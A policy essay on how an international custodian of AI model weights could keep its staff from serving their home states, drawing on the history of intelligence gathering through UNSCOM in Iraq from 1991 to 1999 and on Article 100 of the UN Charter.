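# Keeping the staff of an international AI weight custodian independent of their home states: the law, the UNSCOM case and the safeguards

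## What a weight custodian is and how its staff could serve a home state

An international AI weight custodian would hold the trained weights of AI models for several states and release them only on conditions those states had agreed. No such organisation exists yet. It would need engineers, guards and lawyers, each a citizen of some country, quite possibly one with a strong interest in the weights. International organisations have faced this problem since the League of Nations, and their standard response is a rule that staff obey no government. That rule has failed before, and a failure at a weight custodian could be much harder to repair.

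### Weights, and why states might deposit them

A modern AI model is essentially a long list of numbers called weights. An automated training process adjusts the weights until the model performs well, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

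Whoever has the weights can run the model without asking its developer, provided they also have the computers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how states can guard against losing access to frontier AI, treats possession of the weights as necessary but not sufficient, because a large model also needs a data centre able to serve it.

The summer of 2026 showed why a state might want that kind of insurance. On 2 June, the American company Anthropic gave NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that can find flaws in critical software (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, *Access is Not Safety*, 2026). Ten days later, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and a second model, Fable 5. Anthropic said the order covered even its own foreign employees and that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers (*Statement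 on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). ENISA lost its access, while some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Washington lifted the restrictions after about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to respond by training frontier models together, in a partnership that guarantees members access. A custodian would be a smaller undertaking. Developers or governments would deposit copies of existing models, and a member whose supplier cut it off could claim a copy. But a government that can order a company to cut off foreigners can also forbid it to make the deposit, so the depositing state must also benefit from the arrangement.

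A state that deposits its weights with a custodian might gain credibility. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of its more speculative options is escrow, in which the parties to a deal leave something valuable with a neutral outsider. Here the United States would hand over money, other assets or computing power, and would forfeit them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest see three difficulties: it is unclear when the holder should return the assets, it is hard to set an amount that is both painful to lose and politically possible, and a sufficiently powerful depositor might steal everything back.

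Weights fit this scheme awkwardly because a state that deposits a copy keeps the original and can forfeit only its exclusive hold on the model. Losing that could still be a serious penalty if the custodian had orders to release the copy to other members once the depositor broke its word.

Arms control is another reason to place model weights in custody. To know what a model is being used for, inspectors have to watch every running copy, which is hopeless if copies are everywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore proposes confining the weights to a few physical sites, with security, including against insiders, that another party can verify. It also warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to build.

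### What the custodian would do

Nobody has written an operating manual for a weight custodian, but its main tasks follow from its purpose. Its staff would receive a model's weights and confirm that the file was complete and contained the promised model, since a reluctant depositor could hand over a weaker one. They would store the weights, encrypted, at a small number of sites. They would check the custodian's own sites and logs for signs of copying, and probably also inspect the premises of anyone to whom it had released a model. When a member asked for a release, staff would check whether the agreed conditions held, such as whether the supplier had withdrawn service and whether the receiving data centre was secure. They would then unlock the weights or refuse and explain why.

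Much of this is judgement. An assessor decides whether a data centre is secure enough, and a lawyer decides whether three weeks without service counts as a withdrawal. These are the decisions that a government with a friend on the staff would want to influence.

### Existing proposals and what they say about staff

Several published schemes come close to a weight custodian. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would set standards and carry out inspections. The paper also describes a computing cluster run jointly by the United States, its allies and private companies. Members could use the resulting model remotely, which would limit the number of copies, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country.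 Belfield compares this transfer to a central enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations, and would have the agency oversee both the transfer and the recipients. President Eisenhower first suggested an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material, which would have been closer to a custodian, but governments ended up with the IAEA instead.

Other proposals build custody into hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out "model locking", in which AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would stay unusable outside authorised sites until an oversight body granted a key. The oversight body would control release almost as a custodian does, except that the developer would keep the locked file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws on designs for chips with built-in rules, which a quorum of states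 could set, and argues for an institution with a role like the IAEA's.

All of these need trustworthy people, if only to grant the key, but the proposals cover those people in much less detail than the machinery. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey do not discuss staff. Patell and Guest discuss personnel, but they mean American officials whose records might reassure rivals, and their section on escrow leaves open who would work for the third party. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what AI security most needs. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth in importance, while vetting of personnel with access to sensitive AI capabilities was among the priorities but outside the top ten for importance.

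In Belfield's more detailed account, the joint cluster would stand in the United States, and the American national security community would run its personnel security. Belfield says that many government facilities with strict security require staff to be citizens or even born in the country, to have no close relatives in hostile states, to disclose their finances and to get permission to travel. These rules are meant to select people loyal to one state alone, whereas a custodian serving many states needs employees who serve none of them at work. An American guard at a custodian who reported to Washington would be spying, although the same reporting would be part of the job under Belfield's arrangement.

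Even for a national project, citizenship is a rough guide to loyalty. Belfield notes that Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, and that several of the other atomic spies were Americans.

### The international civil servant and UNSCOM

The status of international civil servant fits the custodian's needs. An international civil servant is employed by an international organisation, owes official duties to it alone and may not take instructions from a government. Article 100 of the UN Charter is the best-known statement of this rule, and it binds member states as well as staff. An employee still keeps her passport, probably has parents and a house in her home state (the state of which she is a national), and may hope for a job there afterwards. The rule governs her official conduct but leaves these ties in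 place, so it needs other safeguards around it.

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected and destroyed Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991 to 1999. Its staff worked under a UN mandate, but in 1999 it emerged that United States intelligence had gathered information through it. The Security Council replaced it that December with a new body, UNMOVIC. The case is a worrying precedent for any weight custodian because this intelligence gathering happened even though UNSCOM was part of the UN and backed by its Charter.

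### Four ways to serve a home state

The crudest way for staff to serve a home state is to steal the weights. A storage engineer could copy the file during maintenance at the request of her country's intelligence service and take it home. The depositor would no longer have exclusive control of the model, and the other members would be at a disadvantage because a rival could use it without following the rules that bind them. If the home state misused the model or let it be stolen again, people with no connection to the custodian could also be harmed.

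An employee can also do damage by passing on information. Suppose a clerk tells his embassy which alarms are out of service, or which members intend to vote against a release. Nothing goes missing, so nobody reports a breach. But the first disclosure makes every depositor's weights a little easier to steal, and the second gives his state an advantage in negotiations with the other members. UNSCOM's trouble was of this kind, since it involved information reaching a government.

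A staff member could serve his home state by blocking a release that is due, without stealing anything or passing on secrets. For example, a member of the treaty has lost its supplier and is entitled to the weights. One of the key-holders, the staff whose shares of a secret are needed to unlock the weights, comes from the supplier's country. He falls ill on the day, then raises a doubt about the recipient's backup power, then asks for a second legal opinion. Each step is defensible and, from outside, looks like commendable caution. The delay harms the member waiting for the model and shows other members that their own guarantee may be worth little.

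Staff could also do the opposite and help along a release that is not due. An assessor could certify that a data centre in her home state meets the security conditions when she knows it does not, and the weights would be sent there with all the required signatures. This would harm the depositor and the other members much as a theft would, but no one would investigate because the records would show a lawful transfer.

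Discussions of weight security mostly concern preventing copying and the leaks that make it easier. That focus is too narrow for a custodian, because some states join it for access. It would fail those states if it let one member's nationals veto releases, even if it never lost a file.

### One copy, and how long it stays valuable

An inspector's notes describe a factory, a stock of chemicals or the layout of a site, whereas a model's weights are the model itself. Leaked notes reveal part of what was there on a certain day, and the inspected state can respond by moving its equipment or changing the locks. A thief with one copy of the weights can do everything with the model that its owner can, and the loss is irreversible because nobody can prove that every stolen copy has been destroyed.

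Conditions attached to the model do not reliably hold after it is stolen either. Gomes cites work by Qi and colleagues in which as few as ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised a model's safety training.

The need for computers reduces this danger somewhat. A thief without data centres can make only limited use of a frontier model, and Gomes cites figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and roughly 15% in China. But this gives a custodian little reassurance, because the two countries best equipped to exploit stolen weights also have some of the most formidable intelligence services. Chips that bind a model to approved machines might one day make a stolen file useless, but Gomes accepts that older chips without such controls will stay in service for a long time.

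Time reduces it further, because open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, keep catching up with closed ones. The latest estimate, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), measured how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider for hacking and cyber defence, the abilities at issue in the June cut-off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, put it at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

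None of these researchers was writing about theft, so applying their figures to how long a stolen model would keep its advantage is an inference. If the figures do apply, a thief who took the best publicly available model in December 2026 would gain about three months over someone who waited and downloaded an equivalent, or about half a year in cyber capability. The downloadable models are already capable, which shrinks the thief's gain further: Epoch AI reported in October that one of them, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The estimate of the thief's lead is probably too low for a custodian that holds models their developers have never released, because it is based on models already on the market. It also assumes that open-weight models stay available. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises planners not to rely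 on that, because Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese ones in July 2026.

Disloyal staff are still a serious problem when weights lose their value quickly, but the short shelf life changes which kinds of disloyalty matter most. A key-holder who stalls a release for three months does nearly as much harm as one who refuses outright, because the model loses much of its value while the member waits. A custodian must keep taking in new models to be useful, because once its newest model is a few months old, it holds little that its members could not download. An engineer who stays in her post unnoticed can therefore pass each new model to her home state, whereas one who is caught after copying a single model gives it only a brief advantage.

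## What happened inside UNSCOM between 1991 and 1999

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM to carry out a bargain with Iraq. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM would check the declaration and destroy the weapons, the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme, and the Council would then lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM until 1997, expected the work to be technical and quick. In an interview for a Yale oral history of the UN, Ekeus (2000) remembered rushing to start because each day of delay cost Iraq about $30 million.

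Iraq soon ended that hope. In May 1991 inspectors found freshly burned papers outside the laboratories of a chemical weapons plant. In June guards kept a team out of a suspected nuclear site, and Iraqis fired at the inspectors who chased trucks leaving by the back. From then on UNSCOM had to search a country that was hiding things from it. Several governments had spy planes, satellites and codebreakers, but UNSCOM had none of its own.

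Over the next eight years, information reached governments through UNSCOM by four routes: experts on loan to the inspection teams, a radio-scanning operation that Ekeus approved, an American system that replaced it in 1998 and, if the Washington Post was right, antennas that American technicians hid in UNSCOM's own equipment. Press reports often treated these as one, but different people are to blame for each.

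### Experts on loan

UNSCOM borrowed its weapons experts from governments. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), written by a former inspector, reports that about ten countries assigned hundreds of experts, many from national defence laboratories, for two weeks or more at a time. During a mission they had the privileges and immunities of international civil servants and were ordered to take no instructions from outside the UN. They also signed a contract that made whatever they learned UNSCOM's property and forbade them to report home without the chairman's permission. This was the standard duty of an international civil servant, but these experts would return to their government jobs within weeks.

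In October 1998, before the scandal broke, Scott Ritter described how this worked in practice. Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, had joined UNSCOM in 1991 and led some of its most aggressive inspections. Ekeus knew that a missile expert from an American government laboratory could hardly refuse to brief his employer, so he offered to approve what governments wanted to know if they told him what it was. Ritter (1998) thought this naive. By his account, every inspector supplied by a government gave that government a private debriefing, and so did many academics and people from industry. He said that Russia sent some inspectors purely to collect information, that Russian embassy officials questioned them in Baghdad, and that the embassy then briefed Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. He also said UNSCOM did not mind private debriefings "when the government's on your side".

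"Every inspector" is probably too strong, and Ritter was not neutral about the Russians. Tucker makes the milder claim that national interests influenced many inspectors' thinking, perhaps unconsciously, but that most teams soon came to identify with the UN's goals. The presence of intelligence officers is better established. Drawing on intelligence and military officials, TIME reported in early 1999 that France, Britain and Russia all sent intelligence and weapons experts, and that one of Russia's was a senior KGB officer who had once worked in New York.

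American officials gave conflicting accounts of the Americans on UNSCOM's teams. On 7 January 1999, according to Solomon's *War and Forgetfulness*, the New York Times quoted officials as saying that American spies had worked undercover on the teams. In a Washington Post article the next day, which Klevnas reposted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, officials agreed that American intelligence agents served on teams but insisted that none reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. Ritter wrote in his book, due out that spring, that nine CIA officials were with a team in Iraq during a failed coup in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the New York Times cautioned that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

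Giving UNSCOM intelligence also helped governments get information from it. In Bahrain, where teams trained before flying to Baghdad, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia set up an American-controlled office called Gateway. Its staff briefed inspectors before missions and arranged debriefings afterwards. The inspectors' answers went to the four capitals, whose analysts sent their conclusions back to UNSCOM. From August 1991 an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites that UNSCOM chose. The pilot was formally under UNSCOM's command, which Ekeus valued because Iraq might otherwise have hanged a downed pilot as a spy. But the film went to Washington first, and for some time UNSCOM received only prints and American reports on them. Later it obtained the film itself and hired photo interpreters from other countries.

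UNSCOM could push back against American restrictions. At first the Americans showed their satellite pictures only to other Americans. Ritter recalled that the staff threatened to close Gateway and work without it, and that the Americans then showed the pictures to the Russians and French who were planning inspections too.

### The scanner missions, 1996 to early 1998

By the mid-1990s UNSCOM had concluded that the security forces guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding his weapons. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both, so anyone listening for information about the weapons would also hear about his security. On a visit to Israel in 1995, Ritter asked its intelligence service for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry. Ekeus approved these "special collection missions" in 1996, according to the Post article that Klevnas reposted. The accounts disagree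 about who supplied the equipment. Lynch (1999) reported in the Boston Globe article *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that the United States did.

Inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks, mapped the frequencies and recorded the traffic. They delivered the recordings by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States, where analysts decoded and translated them. Some of the intercepts were warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. These came back too late to help with those inspections, but UNSCOM learned from them how Iraq moved its material.

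This was a UN operation. Ekeus told Lynch that inspectors ran and controlled it, and Ritter, asked whether the United States did, answered "Hell, no." Ekeus also said he had warned Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking weapons might produce information useful for tracking Saddam. Ritter said in 1998 that UNSCOM's legal adviser had checked everything Ekeus authorised against the Council's resolutions.

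Authorisation did not stop governments from getting information about Saddam's security as a by-product. Ritter told Lynch that his team would "dump" anything it found on Saddam's personal safety, but the team could delete only its own copy, and three governments had the recordings. He had been franker in October 1998, when he said that what he learned about the Special Republican Guard, one of the units protecting Saddam, did reach the governments that Ekeus let him work with, and that it was extremely naive to doubt that they found it valuable.

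UNSCOM's leaders understood the political risk. When Ritter proposed closer cooperation with Israel in 1994, Ekeus answered, as Ritter remembered it, "If this gets out, we're dead." He approved it anyway because no other government was offering that kind of help.

### Washington takes over, March 1998

By the end of 1997 Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekeus that year, worried that Iraqi guards would search an inspector and find the equipment. TIME's sources added that the British were tired of listening to thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, offered an automatic system. Ritter gave a different reason for the change. He told Lynch that Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to stop helping so that it could have the whole operation to itself.

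In March 1998 American operatives installed the devices in Baghdad. TIME reported that they were Defense Intelligence Agency officers who entered as members of UNSCOM. *A Most Unusual Collection Agency* (Vest and Madsen 1999) noted that the New York Times attributed the installation to a single CIA man, so the details are uncertain. It is clearer that the new devices monitored only the frequencies that interested the NSA and sent the signals by satellite to its headquarters in Maryland.

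UNSCOM now received only the partial transcripts that the NSA chose to return, whereas Israel's codebreakers had supplied complete ones. The US government let only two people at UNSCOM, Butler and his American deputy Charles Duelfer, see the material. It shut out Ritter, who had run the earlier operation. Officials cited his marriage to a Russian and a Justice Department investigation into whether he had passed classified information to Israel.

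Ritter said that UNSCOM had received no briefings from the new system by the time he resigned in August. US officials replied that they had cut off Ritter but not UNSCOM, and had passed on everything relevant. UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the NSA and look at the raw material.

Lower-ranking staff had doubts too. Ritter told Vest and Madsen that Washington insisted on foreign operators with American security clearances, and that Britain withdrew its staff when the Americans would not explain how they would use the data. UNSCOM then asked Australia for a specialist, who started in Baghdad in July. Within weeks he told Ritter that he was handling a huge volume of data, was getting no feedback on its usefulness and believed this was not UNSCOM's job. Ritter is the only source for this account, but it shows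 how an employee on loan from a government might notice that an operation was being misused before his superiors admitted it.

It is still disputed who agreed to all this. Ritter said that Butler approved the American takeover, but Butler called it "completely false" that he had handed over such a function. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that the Clinton administration confirmed installing the equipment at UNSCOM's request. Butler's denial and the administration's account could both be true if Butler asked for technical help and did not see this as giving up control. In practice he had given up control, since he could not choose the targets, read the full output or limit what Washington did with it.

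### Antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM also watched Iraqi factories by video. Arms Control Today's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq* described some 150 cameras sending pictures to the inspectors' centre in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the American technicians who had installed the relay equipment in 1996 had hidden antennas in it that picked up microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units.

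Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that, unlike the radio interception Washington had already admitted, the antennas were unknown to UNSCOM and gathered information that had nothing to do with prohibited weapons. CBS News, summarising the same Post story, added that the technicians were intelligence operatives and that at least two others, whom the US government had lent to run the camera system, worked for the CIA.

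The evidence here is much thinner than for the scanners. The Post relied on documents and unnamed officials. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, Ekeus and Butler all said they had known of no such operation, though Butler did not rule it out. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US-UK Air Attacks Against Iraq Continue as UN Reviews Policy* (1999) quoted him the day after the Post's report: "Did someone piggyback on us for their own purposes? I don't know."

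| Channel | Who authorised it | Who knew | Who received the material | Did it serve the mandate? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lent experts, 1991–98 | UNSCOM asked for them; Ekeus allowed some reports home | UNSCOM's leaders, at least in general | UNSCOM and the experts' own governments | The inspections did; private debriefings did not | US officials admitted that intelligence officers served on teams; the debriefings rest mainly on Ritter |
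| Scanner missions, 1996 to early 1998 | Ekeus | Ekeus and a small unit; he warned Council members of the by-product | Britain, Israel and the United States; UNSCOM after decoding | Yes, with a by-product useful to governments | Ekeus and Ritter on the record; US officials confirmed it |
| American monitoring, from March 1998 | Washington, at UNSCOM's request by its own account; Butler denied handing over control | Butler, Duelfer and a few allied specialists; Ritter in part | The NSA; Butler and Duelfer saw extracts | In part | US officials confirmed it but disputed Ritter's account of what they withheld |
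| Hidden antennas, from 1996 | US intelligence alone, reportedly | Nobody at UNSCOM, reportedly | US intelligence | No | Unnamed officials and documents; the White House would not comment |

### Admissions, denials and motives

The story broke on 6 January 1999 in the Boston Globe and the Washington Post. The official denials over the next few days were narrower than they seemed. State Department spokesman James Rubin denied that Washington and UNSCOM's staff had ever gathered intelligence together "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, noted that this did not rule out an operation that was meant to find weapons but also produced intelligence useful to Washington. Within a day officials were describing such an operation. They said the extra information was a bonus and blamed Iraq for using the same men to guard its ruler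 and hide its weapons. One White House aide told TIME that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

This defence has some merit. The Council's resolutions called on states to help UNSCOM, Iraq really was deceiving inspectors, and Ekeus had knowingly accepted the intelligence by-product. The defence is weaker for the period after March 1998, when the government that gained this extra intelligence also decided how much intelligence UNSCOM received, and it does not cover the hidden antennas at all.

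Butler made the most sweeping denial. He told reporters, "We have never conducted spying for anybody," and also denied having facilitated it. He can be believed about his own intentions, but his government backers had already contradicted him on whether UNSCOM had helped American intelligence.

Annan's position is less clear. According to the first reports, he was worried about the UN's credibility and had "convincing evidence" that UNSCOM had helped Washington. His spokesman then said that he had no evidence of any kind, and Rubin reported that Annan had telephoned the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, to support Butler. A source with access to Annan's staff told Lippman and Goshko that neither side was being candid, because Annan's team wanted Butler gone but could not risk a breach with Washington. American officials also blamed Annan's office for the leaks. They may well have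 been right, but a hostile motive would not make the leaks false, and the same officials confirmed much of the leaked content within two days.

Ritter is the richest source but a difficult one. He resigned because, as he saw it, Washington kept stopping inspections that might have led to a confrontation with Iraq. The American use of UNSCOM for intelligence became his main charge only later, and by March 1999 he was saying that the United States had "perverted the UNSCOM process", according to The Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999). He told Vest and Madsen that no American spy could have worked in Baghdad under UNSCOM cover without his knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with the antenna report. In a later film he described a White House meeting at which Butler and American officials fitted an inspection to a bombing timetable. Butler (2001) called this a fabrication. Ritter's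 testimony is most useful where others confirm it, as they do for the scanners and his exclusion in 1998.

For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. Among its complaints was that they studied maps of troop movements, military ciphers and telephone networks. When an interviewer read Ritter the list in 1998, he said he had done all of it and more, because Iraq had scattered its weapons programme across the institutions involved. After the press reports, an Iraqi ambassador said they proved that Iraq's grievances were justified, according to The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges*.

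Ekeus later supported part of Iraq's case. In 2002 he accused the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspection teams for their own ends, including to track Saddam. He said these governments had at times created crises that could have served as a basis for military action. The Irish Times reported his remarks in *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*, and within weeks Iraq's UN ambassador sent them to the Security Council with a formal request to circulate them (Aldouri's letter of 2002, *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). In 1999 Ekeus had defended the scanner missions as a UN operation. The two views are compatible, since governments can exploit an operation that the chairman controls.

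### Did UNSCOM's information guide the December 1998 bombing?

From 16 to 19 December 1998, American and British forces bombed Iraq in Operation Desert Fox. Their stated reason was Iraq's refusal to cooperate with UNSCOM. If they chose their targets with UNSCOM's help, then inspectors who had entered buildings under a UN flag had also been gathering targeting information for the bombing.

The best evidence for this is the target list, which the defence analyst William Arkin published in the Washington Post on 17 January 1999. Of 100 targets, Arkin's *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* counted 49 that belonged to the regime itself, such as palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 connected with chemical or biological weapons or missiles. About a fifth of the targets were involved in protecting Saddam, compared with two installations in the whole 1991 war. One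 target was the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, the presidential secretary who ran the concealment effort and whom Ritter's team had studied closely. Arkin, who spoke to almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the planning, wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting buildings became the basis of the folders used for bombing them.

No official admitted on the record that the United States had used the intercepts to choose targets, and Lynch wrote in the Globe that it was unclear whether it had. Some retellings left out this doubt. WSWS's *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* (1999), for instance, stated as fact that the intercepts were used this way and added that the aim was to kill Saddam. Officials conceded to TIME that the devices had recorded details of possible bombing targets, but they called the help moderate because the United States was already watching Iraq by every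 other means it had. Some of the sites, including Saddam's quarters outside Baghdad, had also been targets in 1991.

Arkin's claim is easily confused with the one about the intercepts. American planners quite likely drew on what UNSCOM had learned about Iraq's security forces over seven years, since Washington had much of that knowledge through Gateway, the U-2 and its own experts. No one has proven that the 1998 intercepts in particular decided where bombs fell. The difference may not matter much to an inspected state, because in either case letting inspectors in made the country easier to bomb.

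### Why UNSCOM ended

UNSCOM had stopped working before newspapers reported any of this. Iraq barred its inspections on 5 August 1998 and its monitoring on 31 October. The staff left Baghdad just before the December strikes, and Iraq then refused to let them return. In October, more than two months before the first report, Ritter told his interviewer that "UNSCOM's dead". He expected a political compromise that would keep up the appearance of inspections.

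Iraq's obstruction began in 1991 and the scanners arrived in 1996, so the obstruction cannot have been a response to the eavesdropping. Butler put most weight on the obstruction. He thought Iraq could have been rid of its weapons and of sanctions in about a year, and that its refusal to cooperate determined everything that followed. But he also came to believe that Washington wanted more than disarmament. Albright had said publicly that sanctions would stay until Saddam went, which left Iraq with little reason to comply. Butler's interviewer told him that both Duelfer and the Russian ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, believed that during 1998 Iraq had given up hope of sanctions relief. Butler thought they might be right, though he found talk of lost hope too kind to a regime he considered determined to keep its weapons.

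The Security Council was by then too divided to make Iraq cooperate with inspections. The United States and Britain wanted full disarmament before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring. All three also disliked Butler. Desert Fox widened the split and left Iraq without inspectors.

Even if the newspapers had printed nothing in January 1999, UNSCOM would still have been outside Iraq, with Iraq refusing to readmit it and three permanent members of the Council tired of it. It probably could not have resumed work under Butler. The revelations mattered because they ruled out repairing UNSCOM and sending it back under a new chairman. A month after the first reports, Butler announced that he would not seek another term, although Council members had been attacking him long before the reports appeared. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and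 in December the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC.

The scandal created distrust of UNSCOM, and perhaps of its leaders, but did not discredit intrusive inspection itself. In March 1999 a UN panel called for monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive, though most of the panel's members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. It also recommended UN employees over borrowed experts. Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* recounts that Annan nominated Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM, to run UNMOVIC in January 2000. Despite strong American support for Ekeus, the Council did not approve him and chose Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA.

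Secrecy also damaged UNSCOM, but more slowly. To protect its sources, UNSCOM had to withhold evidence from the Council that employed it, partly because its staff believed that France and Russia were passing information to Iraq. Ritter described how Iraq would accuse the inspectors of provocation and Council members would ask what they were looking for, but UNSCOM could not tell them. Weiner (1999) argued in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* that this left UNSCOM unable to withstand the charge of serving the United States, its main supplier of spying technology. That explanation fits the record better than one in which a single leak brought UNSCOM down, because its reliance on secret help had been eroding its support for years before its critics learned, in January 1999, what some of that help had been.

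### Disloyal people and a dependent institution

If the report of 2 March 1999 is accurate, the technicians who hid the antennas are the clearest case of personal disloyalty. UNSCOM had given them access to its equipment for its own work, and they secretly used it for their home state. Inspectors who briefed an embassy or an intelligence service without the chairman's permission also broke their undertakings, whether the government was Russian, French or American. UNSCOM was partly to blame, because it had filled sensitive posts with people whose governments paid them and expected them to return.

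An inspector's nationality and source of pay were still poor guides to how he would behave. Ritter drew a UN salary until early 1994, but from July 1995 the Pentagon paid him, because new UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from hiring him again. UNSCOM had to ask Washington every six months to extend his contract. Yet, at least by his own account, he quarrelled with his government for years over UNSCOM's independence, and he was eventually cut off from US intelligence. Ritter also said the chairman trusted Nikita Smidovich, a Russian colleague, not to report to Moscow, at a time when UNSCOM treated Russia as a source of leaks.

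The American takeover of 1998 did not require a disloyal employee. Even if Butler was entirely faithful to the UN, as he maintained, he had no independent way to find out what the NSA was keeping. UNSCOM had been in a better position in 1996, when three governments were processing the recordings and Israel was returning full transcripts. That arrangement spread sensitive material more widely, but it kept any one government from deciding alone what UNSCOM learned. By 1998 UNSCOM could pay its bills, because Iraqi oil revenue was funding inspections, but it still could not decode a radio message by itself.

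A chairman with a strong position could resist some of this pressure. Ekeus told the Americans more than once that he would shut down the U-2 flights unless they ran them his way, and he told Council members that they would have to pass a joint decision to compel him. Ritter noted that Ekeus could do this because he had a senior post in the Swedish foreign service to return to. Butler had given up his diplomatic career and, in Ritter's view, believed that he needed Albright's backing to keep his job. Ritter claimed that Butler cancelled an inspection after she telephoned him. Butler replied that he was the executive chairman and made the decisions.

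Nobody was well placed to check the chairman. UNSCOM had its own funding and reported to the Security Council. Ekeus valued this arrangement because it kept the General Assembly from interfering and the Secretary-General from softening the reports, but it also left the chairman to deal with the United States largely alone. When the scandal broke, Annan's spokesman could truthfully say that Annan had no operational oversight. The 21 commissioners who gave UNSCOM its name met twice a year, and Ritter said they had no say in its operations.

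A weight custodian could be in the same position if one member built its secure hardware, ran its intrusion alarms and supplied the only people able to interpret them. Even if all the custodian's staff kept their oaths, that member could still learn who was entering the vault and decide which warnings the custodian received.

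## Writing the duty of loyalty into the founding treaty

The experts governments lent to UNSCOM had signed contracts not to report home without permission, and by several accounts some reported home anyway. Stricter wording would not have stopped all of them, but it could close gaps in the standard texts. For example, a government that questioned an expert after his mission arguably broke no rule, even if the expert broke his contract by answering.

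### Article 100 and its League origins

Article 100 of the UN Charter has one paragraph for staff and one for states. Under the first, staff "shall not seek or receive instructions from any government" or other outside authority in their work. They must also avoid any action that might "reflect on their position as international officials responsible only to the Organization". Under the second, each member state undertakes to respect the international character of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities".

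Both paragraphs use the verb "seek", so an attempt is enough to break them. An official breaks the rule by asking an embassy for orders, even if the embassy doesn't reply, and a government breaks its promise by pressuring an official, even if she refuses.

UN Secretaries-General have also read "instructions" broadly. When American authorities investigated the loyalty of Americans in the Secretariat in the early 1950s, the Secretary-General held that dismissing someone merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions. A UN survey of practice in the later 1980s describes an official who circulated a government's draft proposal to colleagues without saying where it came from. The Secretary-General censured him for becoming an unauthorised channel between a delegation and the Secretariat, and the official appealed to the UN's Administrative Tribunal.

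Article 100 contains no explicit rule on secrecy. Even read broadly, it does little to bind former staff, because it concerns how staff do their jobs. An engineer who copied weights for her country unasked, out of patriotism, would not have broken the rule against taking instructions. Only the vague sentence about actions that reflect on her position would cover what she did.

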